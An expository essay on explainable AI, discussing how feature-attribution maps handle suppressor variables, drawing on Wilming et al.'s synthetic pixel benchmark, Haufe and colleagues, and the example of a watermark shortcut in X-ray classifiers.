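In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) propose that a feature can count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the class, even if the model uses it. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker level. A doctor who sees that sex was important to the model may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

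A test of this standard used artificial pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal was in the upper and lower left, and a strong source of noise affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore contained only suppressors. LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all marked the upper right in maps averaged over many pictures, even when the linear classifiers were almost perfect. The methods that did best use information about how pixels vary with the model's output or the class across the training data.

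But a method based on covariance can fail to show which pixels a classifier uses. If the example had a third pixel that always equals z, one classifier could subtract pixel 2 from pixel 1 while another read only pixel 3. Their outputs would be the same on every ordinary picture, so both would get the same covariance map, with values 1, 0 and 1, although they use no pixels in common. Wilming and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own results. For single pictures, the maps from the two best methods closely matched their average maps and hardly resembled the pictures they were supposed to explain.

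Their criterion doesn't require a map to mark every pixel related to the class, since they accept that a model may use only some of them. It would still rule out marking pixel 2. But if a faulty camera recorded pixel 2 as 0 in every picture, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 100% to 69%, and a map that marked only pixel 1 wouldn't show this vulnerability.

The answer also depends on how pixel 2 changes. Editing it in the image file changes the output. But if the noise comes from the lighting, changing the lighting affects both pixels equally, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues make this point about a similar model. Metrics that remove pixels test the effect of editing the file. Kelly and Chockler likewise treat pixels as causally independent, and they say all tools that work without access to a model's internals do the same. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) suggests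 that pixels may be causally connected and that good explanations will need to account for this.

A map that marks pixel 2 is therefore faithful to how the classifier responds to edited pictures, but it doesn't show why the classifier uses that pixel. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another feature to make its output independent of sex. A regulator needs to know which, but a score for each feature doesn't distinguish between the two.

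*Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can be useful to a classifier only as a suppressor, and that feature attribution alone can't distinguish this from a shortcut. So a saliency map that correctly marks a printed symbol on an X-ray shows that the classifier responds to the symbol, but not that it uses the symbol as a sign of disease. To check for a shortcut, a hospital would have to test whether the symbol is more common in one class and whether the classifier still works on X-rays without it.
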